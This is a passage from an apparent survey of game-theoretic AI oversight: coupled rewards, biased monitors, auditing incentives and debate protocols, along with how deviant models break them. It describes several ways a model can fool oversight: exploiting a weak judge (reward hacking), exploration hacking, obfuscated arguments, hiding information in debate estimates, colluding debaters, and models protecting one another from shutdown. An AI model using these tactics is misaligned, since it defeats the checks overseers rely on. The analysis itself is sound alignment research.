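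The penalty for disagreement works here because the agents' biases are equally large and opposite, so two agents that have to stay close together end up near θ. Such a penalty would not normally produce the right answer, because the agents could agree on any number. If agent 2's bias were always twice as large as agent 1's, agent 2's penalty would have to be about twice as steep. With equal penalties in that case and a b₁ of 0.2, both agents would end up about 0.1 weeks too low.

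In the general version, the agents' remaining disagreement, divided by η, equals b₂ − b₁. Since the company knows how the biases are related, it can work out both from this difference, which the reward formula uses to cancel them. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow a known relation. In that case, the method no longer reaches the ideal outcome, and they leave open how best to couple rewards.

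### When one agent ignores its rewards

Suppose agent 2 chooses θ + d whatever its reward. Agent 1 still responds to the penalty, and its best-response equation now gives an error of

(2ηb₁ + (1 − η)d) / (1 + η).

With b₁ at 0.2, η at 0.1 and d at 1, agent 1's error is 0.94/1.1, or about 0.85 weeks. The table shows other values of η.

| η | Agent 1's error in equilibrium | Agent 1's error if agent 2 is always 1 week too high |
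|---|---|---|
| 1 (no coupling) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

The settings that are most accurate in equilibrium are also where agent 1 copies a deviant most closely. At an η of 0.1, the remaining disagreement is 0.145 weeks. Dividing by η gives 1.45, which the reward formula uses as the difference between the two biases. The formula therefore corrects agent 1 as if b₁ were −0.73, when b₁ is actually 0.2, and pushes agent 1 upwards.

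Agent 1 would lose 4.35 if it kept to its equilibrium action while agent 2 was a week too high, compared with 0.52 if it followed agent 2. Training on these rewards would teach a model that has the right answer to copy one that doesn't use it.

Suspicion alone can increase error. Suppose agent 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that agent 2 is stuck a week too high. If agent 2 is responding normally and doesn't know about the suspicion, agent 1's error rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If agent 2 does know, it moves towards agent 1, which gives agent 1 a reason to move further. They settle at errors of 0.23 and 0.15, which together are about as bad as having no coupling. The agents here imitate the errors they expect from one another, whereas those in Bergemann and Morris's testing example offset them.

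Coupling can still be worthwhile if deviants are rare and mild. If agent 1 can tell when agent 2 is stuck a week too high, an η of 0.1 beats no coupling as long as agent 2 is stuck less than about 10% of the time. If the deviant is ten weeks too high, the limit falls to about 0.1%, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

### Limiting the pull

The company could cap the coupling by making the penalty quadratic in the disagreement up to a threshold and linear beyond it. This limits how far the penalty can push an agent from its preferred action, however extreme the other agent is. The equilibrium is still unique, and it is the same as without the cap when the biases are small enough to keep the disagreement below the threshold.

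The cap is hard to set. To correct biases of up to 0.5 weeks at an η of 0.1, the penalty must be able to move an agent by 0.45 weeks. A deviant can move agent 1 that far in the wrong direction, so agent 1's error can still reach 0.2 + 0.45, or 0.65 weeks. That is much less than the 8.2 weeks that a deviant ten weeks too high would cause without a cap, but only a modest improvement on 0.85. A cap designed for biases of up to 0.2 weeks would keep agent 1's error below 0.4, but it would leave errors of 0.32 if the biases were really 0.5 and −0.5.

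Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, find that a similar limit is optimal in a related problem. A decision-maker receives advice from an adviser who is truthful with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. The rule with the best worst-case payoff takes moderate advice at face value and treats extreme advice as if it lay on the edge of a "trust region". Caution again has a drawback: when there are only two possible states of the world and the adviser is truthful less than half the time, the best rule ignores all advice, even when it is truthful. With more possible states, advice can remain useful at lower probabilities of truthfulness.

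Competition between biased models can also work when their rewards aren't tied together, but it has the same problem. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a user compares several AI models and picks the one that will help most. Some weighted combination of the models' goals must come close to the user's, though no single model has to share them. For example, several drug companies might each offer doctors a model that favours the company's drugs but otherwise serves patients' interests. Collina and colleagues prove that, in any Nash equilibrium, the user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model. Otherwise, at least one company would gain by offering that perfectly aligned model and winning the user over.

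This argument needs every company to respond to the others. Suppose one of two companies offers a useless model whatever its rival does. The doctor will choose the rival's model even if it is only slightly better than useless, so the rival can favour its own drugs the rest of the time. Collina and colleagues say a key direction for further work is finding guarantees that demand less of the participants.

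### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

Developers already let weaker models set the rewards of stronger ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge had no help, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

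Bergemann and colleagues study a different weakness, which is that the monitor may have its own agenda. In their model, the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A strong actor learns θ but prefers θ + b. A weak monitor never learns θ, but it can detect the actor's bias b, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor prefers θ + w, where w is its own bias. The human's loss is the square of the difference between the actor's action and θ.

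The human can give the monitor more or less power. It might only approve the actor or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5, which costs the human 1/12 on average. It might choose which actions to permit. Or it might choose any reward, in which case it will pick one that makes the actor choose θ + w. With w at 0.1, their formulas give these losses for the human:

| What the monitor controls | Loss if the actor is unbiased | Loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 |
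|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving the monitor more power always benefits the monitor, but not always the human. In this example, approval is best for the human when the chance of a biased actor is below about 9%, and control of rewards is best when that chance is above about 12%.

### Making the monitor honest

The human can do better by offering the monitor a restricted menu of rewards. The monitor reports the actor's bias as b̂, and the actor then receives a reward of −2b̂a for any action a from 0 to 1. This reward makes the actor behave as if its bias were b − b̂, so it chooses θ if the monitor reports honestly.

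Under the scheme described so far, though, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would understate b by 0.1 so that the actor would choose θ + 0.1. To prevent this, Bergemann and colleagues add two extreme actions that are never right, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and forbid all other actions outside the range from 0 to 1. They set the rewards for the extreme actions so that the actor takes 1.8 exactly when it would otherwise want an action above 1, and −0.8 exactly when it would otherwise want one below 0. After an honest report, the actor wants θ, which is always within that range.

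If the monitor understates b by 0.1, the actor's target becomes θ + 0.1, which is above 1 whenever θ is above 0.9. The actor then takes action 1.8, which is also bad for the monitor. The monitor's average loss is 0.056 if it lies and 0.01 if it is honest. Overstating b leads to action −0.8 in the same way.

The human doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only that its size is at most some limit W. The upper extreme action then has to be greater than

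1 + W + √(W² + 2W),

and the lower one is 1 minus the upper one. An upper action of 1.8 covers biases of up to about 0.178 in either direction. Within the limit, honesty is the monitor's only best choice, and the human loses nothing. Bergemann and colleagues call this result "robust", meaning that it holds for any monitor bias within the limit and any bias of the actor. It doesn't cover an actor that responds to rewards in some other way.

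### When the actor or the monitor deviates

The threat of an extreme action works only because the actor would take it after a lie and not otherwise. If the actor always takes 1.8, the monitor's report changes nothing, so the monitor has no reason to be honest. The human then loses the average of (1.8 − θ)², which is about 1.77, compared with 1/12, or about 0.08, under the fixed action of 0.5. Tolerating a more biased monitor makes this loss larger. If W is 0.5, the upper action has to be above 2.6, and the human loses about 4.6 if the actor always takes that action.

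The actor also has to give its reward exactly the right weight relative to its own preferences. At half that weight, it never takes the action 1.8 when the monitor understates a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, so the threat fails. If an unbiased actor overweights the reward by 10%, it takes an extreme action 8% of the time even when the monitor is honest, which leaves the human 0.05 worse off.

Models respond to rewards, but not uniformly. Kenton and colleagues found that training raised accuracy even in models they had prompted to be misaligned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what its grader rewards. They used versions from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if the documents said the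 grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An incentive that controls the late version might therefore have much less effect on the early one. The researchers varied what the models believed the grader rewarded, not the size of the reward, so these results can't show whether either version would give rewards the exact weight the menu needs.

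A monitor can also trigger the extreme actions by mistake. If it honestly underestimates the actor's bias by 0.1, a perfectly responsive actor takes 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The human loses 0.081, almost as much as from ignoring the actor and using the fixed action. A malicious monitor would make its report as wrong as the menu allows. If the menu allows reports that are off by more than 1, it can make a well-behaved actor take an extreme action every time. The human can limit this by leaving implausible reports off the menu. If the menu only includes reports between 0 and 0.3, and the actor's true bias is also in that range, the human loses 0.34 from the worst possible report.

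### What it costs to remove the extreme actions

The simplest protection is to forbid the extreme actions and allow the rest. The monitor will then misreport in its own favor. The table compares the human's losses for a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| Case | With extreme actions | Actions from 0 to 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Both models respond to incentives | 0 | 0.009 |
| The monitor underestimates the actor's bias by 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.035 |
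| The actor always takes the highest permitted action | 1.77 | 0.33 |

Including the extreme actions makes the human 0.009 better off when everything works and 1.44 worse off if the actor is stuck on the highest one. They are therefore worth including only if the chance of such an actor is below about 0.6%. For the most biased monitor that 1.8 can deter, the limit is only about 2%. A developer that can't rule out a deviant actor with that much confidence would do better to accept a slightly dishonest monitor.

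Even the restricted version lets a stuck actor do four times as much harm as the fixed action. Narrowing the range further would reduce this harm but also stop a good actor from choosing the right action when θ is near 0 or 1. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study this kind of trade-off for an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. They work out the best combinations of best-case and worst-case payoff a designer can get. In their model, a designer who will accept a lower worst-case payoff can delegate more decisions, starting with those about people whose outcomes are most uncertain.

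### Giving the monitor a reason to look

In Bergemann and colleagues' paper, the monitor learns the actor's bias without using any resources. If checking for bias takes resources, the monitor needs an incentive to check, and well-behaved actors weaken that incentive.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a solver that can gain Ω by misbehaving and an auditor that decides whether to check. The auditor earns C for catching misbehaviour, loses F for a false alarm, and pays A for each audit. If the solver behaves well with probability p, an audit is worth

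(1 − p)C − pF − A

to the auditor. With C at 10 and F and A at 1, auditing pays only if p is below 9/11, or about 82%. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well exactly 82% of the time, and the auditor checks with probability Ω/P, where P is how much worse off the solver is if an audit catches it. Making P ten times larger therefore doesn't improve the solver's behaviour. It only makes the auditor check a tenth as often.

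This can let one deviant go uncaught. Suppose an auditor faces ten solvers it can't tell apart, and nine behave well while one always misbehaves. The average p is 90%, so the auditor loses 0.9 per audit on average and stops checking. Any other solver that would gain by misbehaving can then do so safely too. To keep the auditor working, the company would have to raise C above 19. With one deviant among a thousand solvers, C would have to be about 2,000. If the auditor is the deviant and never checks, no penalty deters the solvers.

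Agarwal and colleagues responded by changing the rewards during training instead of looking for one fixed set. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One, the solver, wrote programs or declined to answer, and the other wrote tests to expose bugs. After each round, a controller measured the results and chose among eight sets of rewards. The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a simple fixed reward, but the solver declined more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run.

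Such a controller doesn't have to assume that either model is rational, so it could in principle react to a deviant when results get worse. But it could detect changes here because the researchers could run every program against tests with known answers. Where nobody can check the answers, the controller would have to rely on another judge, which might itself be deviant.

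## Debate between two models

Debate relies on the possibility that a judge that cannot check a piece of work can still tell which of two models has the better argument about it. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Because their interests are opposed, a deviant opponent cannot make a debater worse off than it would be in equilibrium. Peer scoring and coupled rewards lack this protection.

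### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each model's reward depends only on winning, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side gains what the other loses. The models choose their own answers and may agree, so neither model has to defend a false answer.

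"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument rather than every relevant consideration. But if both debaters choose their strongest reply at each turn, the outcome of this line is evidence about all the others.

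A short debate can settle a question whose full solution is too long for the judge to read. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Each round halves the range, so about 100 rounds are enough for a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

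All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim's truth as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a test with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. In the debates, one side argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest side won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its wrong digit in advance and so could change its answer during the debate.

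### A guarantee against every opponent

Let w(a, b) be the probability that Alice wins when she uses strategy a and Bob uses strategy b. Bob wins with probability 1 − w(a, b). Suppose honesty, h, is Alice's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, and b* is Bob's. Bob cannot gain by switching to any other strategy b, so

1 − w(h, b) ≤ 1 − w(h, b*), and therefore w(h, b) ≥ w(h, b*).

An honest Alice wins at least as often against any opponent as she does in equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that Bob is rational, so the guarantee holds even if he is confused, broken or malicious. Game theorists call this guaranteed win rate the *value* of the game, and a strategy that secures it a *minimax* or *maximin* strategy.

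In Halpern's terms, an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is immune to one deviant. In his bargaining example, an agent that left the table could reduce the others' payoffs as well as its own. That cannot happen in a two-player debate, because any payoff one debater loses goes to the other.

The guarantee applies to whichever strategy is the equilibrium, which is honesty only if the central claim is true. If human judges have a bias that makes some lie very hard to refute, the same guarantee applies to the liar.

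### Why lying can still pay

The strategy with the best guarantee is not always the best response to a particular opponent. The invented example below gives Alice's chances of winning against a competent challenger, which finds and explains most lies, and a passive one, which hardly objects to anything.

| Alice's strategy | Competent challenger | Passive challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.5 | 0.6 |
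| Lying | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Bob always does better by being competent, and Alice's best response to a competent Bob is honesty. Honesty is therefore her equilibrium strategy, and it guarantees her at least 0.5. If Bob is passive, honesty gives her 0.6, but lying would give her 0.9.

If Alice thinks Bob is passive with probability q, she expects 0.5 + 0.1q from honesty and 0.1 + 0.8q from lying, so lying is better when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A deviant opponent can thus remove her incentive to be honest, even though her payoff from honesty is safe. By contrast, Eliaz's fault tolerance protects honest agents' incentives but not their payoffs.

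Ordinary training could produce a passive challenger. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a model that has gone back to lying. A developer can make this less likely by having each model debate opponents from different stages of training, though Irving and colleagues warn that this may not work. With the figures above, at least three sevenths of those opponents would have to be competent for honesty to remain the better choice.

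A model might also stay passive on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists protection against *exploration hacking* among the things a developer would need. In exploration hacking, a debater avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Losing debates would normally teach Bob to object more, but training cannot reinforce objections he never makes.

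### Limiting the honest side's work

A competent challenger must also find the lie in a reasonable time. The original theory allowed debaters unlimited computing power, so it left open whether a liar could make claims that take far longer to refute than to invent. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that limit how much computation an honest debater needs.

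They represent a task as a computation of T steps, some of which consult human judgement. Alice claims that the result is "yes", and Bob disputes it. The protocol must meet two conditions, with c above one half and s below it:

- If the right answer is "yes" and Alice follows the protocol, she wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is "no" and Bob follows the protocol, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does.

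The debater that follows the protocol has only a limited amount of time, but its opponent may have unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the computation. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, given the earlier results it depends on. If the right answer is "no" but Alice's record ends in "yes", at least one step must be wrong. Bob can find one by running the computation himself and looking for the first place where Alice's record differs from his. Alice cannot make this search longer than the computation itself.

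Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side's work in this version grows as T log T, and that the number of human judgements needed does not grow with T. When human judgement is consistent, the side that is right always wins, so c is 1 and s is 0. In a second version, neither model writes out the whole record. Alice states what the computation should look like halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. Twenty rounds narrow a computation of a million steps to a single step.

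People often disagree, so a third version lets each human judgement be a probability. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves one study out because its methods are flawed. She must estimate what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the company asks raters, and Alice wins the dispute if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. Small errors in many estimates could add up, so the theorem requires that the final result not be too sensitive to them, as measured by a number K. The honest side's guarantee is also weaker, with c at 3/5 and s at 2/5, although repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

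The number of human judgements in this version grows with K² but not with T. Even so, with the published protocol's constants and K = 1, settling a single dispute takes about 20 million judgements, so the theorem is better read as a description of how the number of judgements grows than as a practical procedure.

Later protocols reduce other burdens, such as how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits of the question and transcript. Most of those bits identify the gate that Bob disputes.

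*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of them at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error could reverse the conclusion, so Bob wins by showing that her argument is too fragile.

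Alice may have to defend the chosen paper with a further list of evidence, and so on. With three such levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so about 290 debates give him a 99% chance of catching one. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million items. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. They contrast their result with prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol in which Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's.

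### What "dominant" means here

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, which is a stronger claim than the minimax guarantee. It holds because if a debater with the truth on its side is practically certain to win by being honest, no lie can do noticeably better, even against a passive opponent.

We can infer little from the claim about a debater that is in the wrong. Such a debater can expect to lose to a competent opponent whatever it does, so lying does not hurt its chances, and against a passive opponent it may win by lying.

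In the probabilistic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, even a debater defending the right answer can lose by reporting honestly. Suppose the right answer is "yes" because the computation gives "yes" 70% of the time. In the other 30% of debates, an honest Alice finds that the last step comes out as "no". If she reports this, she loses. If she falsely reports "yes", a competent Bob objects and she still loses, but a passive Bob lets it through and she wins. Against a Bob who never objects, Alice wins about 70% of debates if she is always honest, and all of them if she lies whenever the last step comes out as "no". This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees Alice only a 60% chance of winning.

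Irving and colleagues noticed the general problem that when only winning counts, a debater that is behind will gamble, possibly by misleading the judge. They suggest having the judge give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the opponent the negative of that score. The game stays zero-sum, but a gamble that lowers a debater's average score no longer helps it.

### Rewarding concession

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives a losing debater a reason to stop arguing. The judge evaluates each statement when it is made, assuming nobody will rebut it. If a statement convincingly rebuts the previous one, the debater who made it earns 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding doesn't change the score. The debate may also end at random after each turn.

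In Demski's example, someone asks how to spend $100. The first model suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The second model gains 1 point for this and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second model has no honest answer, so it concedes.

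To see why the penalty is 2 points, suppose a debater has run out of honest replies and considers a false one. The false reply earns 1 point at once. If the debate continues, an honest opponent will rebut it. With a penalty of L points and a probability p that the debate ends first, the false reply is worth

1 − (1 − p)L.

When L is 1, the expected advantage of lying over conceding is p, so lying is always slightly better. When L is 2, the advantage is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. In that case, two debaters who make only honest statements, and concede when they have none, are in equilibrium.

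But the game is no longer zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee doesn't apply. Two kinds of deviant show the effect, if we assume p is 10% and ignore any later exchanges.

- A passive opponent sometimes concedes instead of rebutting a lie. If it does so more than 44% of the time, lying is better than conceding.
- An aggressive opponent answers every objection, honestly or not. If its replies convince the judge more than 56% of the time, a debater that points out a lie loses points on average. It does better to concede, and the lie stands.

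The second problem does not arise in ordinary debate, where conceding means losing and an honest debater has no reason to hold back an objection. Demski acknowledges that a debater unsure of its opponent's honesty might reasonably resign as early as possible.

In the comments, Rohin Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium if every argument, including every honest one, has some rebuttal that convinces the judge at first. In that case, nothing in the structure of the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. If honest play is an equilibrium, there should therefore be a matching equilibrium in which the debaters are at least sometimes dishonest and get the same scores.

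Shah's argument concerns this worst case. If some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal, and the debate is long enough to reach one, the honest side gets the last word and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring too. Demski accepted much of this and added a note to the post conceding that it gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scores. Demski still hoped that false rebuttals, even if they always exist, are harder to find than honest ones. Training might then reach the honest equilibrium first, although the rules do not favour it.

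### When the model that should object is the deviant

A debater's chance of winning can differ from the judge's chance of being right. Suppose Alice has written a flawed program and claims that it is sound. Bob's job is to find flaws, but he wants the program released, so he says nothing. Alice wins, with a higher payoff than in equilibrium, and the company releases the flawed program. Both conditions in the definition of doubly-efficient debate hold only if the model on the true side, here Bob, follows the protocol.

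Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this assumption particularly worrying. They write that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Two copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggest, would have equal ability, but they may also share whatever fault keeps Bob silent.

The company could hold a second debate with the sides swapped. Alice would then argue that the program is flawed and win by telling the truth. The two verdicts would contradict each other, so the company would know there was a problem but not which verdict to believe. If both models want the program released, the company loses even this warning. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that debate works only if the debaters really are adversaries and do not share a goal. Zero-sum rewards are meant to ensure that, but they cannot if the models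 care about something besides their rewards, as the models that protected one another from shutdown apparently did.

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater, so no other model can spoil the verdict. In their protocols, a single untrusted model proves its answer to a judge that checks a small number of human judgements. One family of protocols works when the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. A lie about the answer then requires many false judgements, and spot checks are likely to find one. The method cannot cover every task, because if the answer depends on every judgement being right, the judge would have to check them all.

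A deviant debater can also win honestly and still pursue an aim of its own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine the probabilistic protocol, in which the judge accepts any estimate that is close enough to the truth. One debater, Alice, can shift each estimate slightly in a direction she chooses without hurting her chances of winning. The shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also form beliefs that Alice intended. Holland and colleagues propose an additional check for small errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but does not eliminate it.

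### Three or more debaters

Adding a third debater removes the minimax guarantee. Suppose the judge names one winner, and in equilibrium each of the three debaters wins a third of the time. Carol then deviates by spending her turns supporting Bob's false claim, and Bob now wins 60% of the time, Alice 25% and Carol 15%. The equilibrium ensures only that Carol doesn't gain by deviating. Alice loses too, and Bob gains what they both lose. If only Alice and Carol were debating, Alice would gain whatever Carol lost.

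*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains why the problem is general. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when we add a dummy player who does nothing and whose payoff cancels the other two players' total. Three-player zero-sum games therefore include every difficulty of two-player games that are not zero-sum, and a Nash strategy need not have the best guaranteed payoff.

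More debaters can still make the verdict safer. Computer scientists have long studied *refereed* protocols, in which a weak judge hears two or more parties. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes the judge as assuming that one of them is honest. The judge can settle disagreements two parties at a time and discard the losing answer. If the honest party always wins such a dispute, as in the simplest doubly-efficient protocol, a true answer survives any number of deviants as long as one honest party defends it. *Refereed Learning* reports that one protocol of this kind is in commercial use among competing, self-interested parties.

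Holding the disputes in pairs can also restore the incentive to be honest. Return to the earlier table, and suppose Alice debates one of her colleagues, chosen at random, under two-player zero-sum rewards. If one colleague is passive, the result depends on how many others there are:

| Models in the group | Chance that Alice's challenger is passive | Alice's chance of winning if honest | If lying |
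|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.525 | 0.30 |

Three models are enough here to keep honesty the better choice when one colleague is passive, whereas the earlier majority vote needed five to tolerate one fault. This comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because it depends on the invented figures and assumes the third model can find the lie. If Alice can hide a flaw so well that no challenger finds it in time, all her colleagues are effectively passive, and adding more of them doesn't help.

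## Prover-estimator debate and what training finds

Alice may be able to hide a flaw that well without knowing where it is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

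### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Alice claims that it has no factors, and splits this into the claim that there is no factor below some number X and the claim that there is none above X. Bob knows that at least one of the two claims is false. If he could reliably say which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure.

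They also give a more general recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks another statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice can then split each assertion the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

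The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In two honest arguments about the physics problems, about 30 steps covered less than half of each argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. A dishonest opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere, just as Bob does when he is right.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem only by making the debaters work through the whole human-checkable argument. The more recent *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, reduces how much the judge has to read, but it assumes all-powerful debaters, who would find any flaw.

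### How the protocol works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice tries to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". The software draws a random answer with that probability. Alice gets a tiny reward if it matches hers.
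2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim. His estimate for one can depend on the answers to those before it.
4. The software draws random answers to the subclaims from Bob's estimates and works out whether they make the current claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she gets this result minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by a weight for the round. If she said "too high", she gets the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
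5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum.

In a simplified obfuscated argument, one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Bob only has to report his uncertainty, whereas the older game would have required him to pick out the false subclaim, and he would have succeeded one time in ten.

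### What an honest prover can count on

The first theorem, *completeness*, protects an honest Alice if her argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if Bob's estimates for the subclaims are all off by less than some ε, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1.

Suppose three subclaims are all true and Bob rates each at 90%. If the main claim holds whenever at least two subclaims are true, his estimates imply a probability of 97.2% for it, so his error shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.8. If the main claim needs all three, his estimates imply 72.9%, and the error grows to 27.1 points.

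Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. Under these conditions, her expected payoff from honesty is at least

(1 − ε)/n,

where n is the length of the question in bits. It doesn't matter what Bob does or how much computing power he has. If stability and knowledge each fail on at most a share γ of questions, the guarantee still covers at least 1 − 2γ of them.

In the proof, suppose Bob's first estimate is badly wrong. Alice says in which direction, and always picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. At some point his estimates for a whole set of subclaims must come within ε of the truth, or the human judge will contradict him in the last round. Because the argument is stable, these estimates imply a nearly correct probability for the claim above them. This conflicts with the estimate Bob gave one round earlier, and Alice's reward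 is the difference.

Alice may have lost in earlier rounds, so the weights have to grow quickly. With ε at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, each round counts 80 times as much as the one before. If Alice catches Bob in a round with weight w, she gains at least 0.05w on average, while her earlier losses total at most about 0.013w.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support every human judgement in the original argument. The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. Ten papers that reuse one faulty dataset may look like ten independent pieces of evidence, and a majority vote among them could then make a false conclusion look stable.

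### What an estimator can do about a liar

The second theorem, *soundness*, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn, and it does not require stability. Fix any strategy for Alice. Some Bob then exists against whom her average payoff is at most

(her share of right answers)/n + η,

where η is as small as the designer likes. The average is over questions, so she may do better on some of them.

Bob may call on Alice's own model at every step of his computation. If the debate has d rounds with q subclaims each, his size grows in proportion to

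q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η².

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as effort comparable to Alice's. That is true of how the computation grows as questions get longer, because q stays fixed, but the amount required is impractical. When the full human-checkable argument has n² steps, the theorem sets q in proportion to 2(8/ε)². If ε is 0.1 and we ignore the unstated constants, q is 12,800 and 2^(2q) has over 7,700 digits.

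The proof also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. It shows only that a Bob of limited size exists. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting any estimate that Alice could tell apart from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure.

The order of play matters because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob then responds to it. Economists call a stable outcome of such a sequence a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. An honest Alice can safely go first because her guarantee holds whatever strategy Bob uses.

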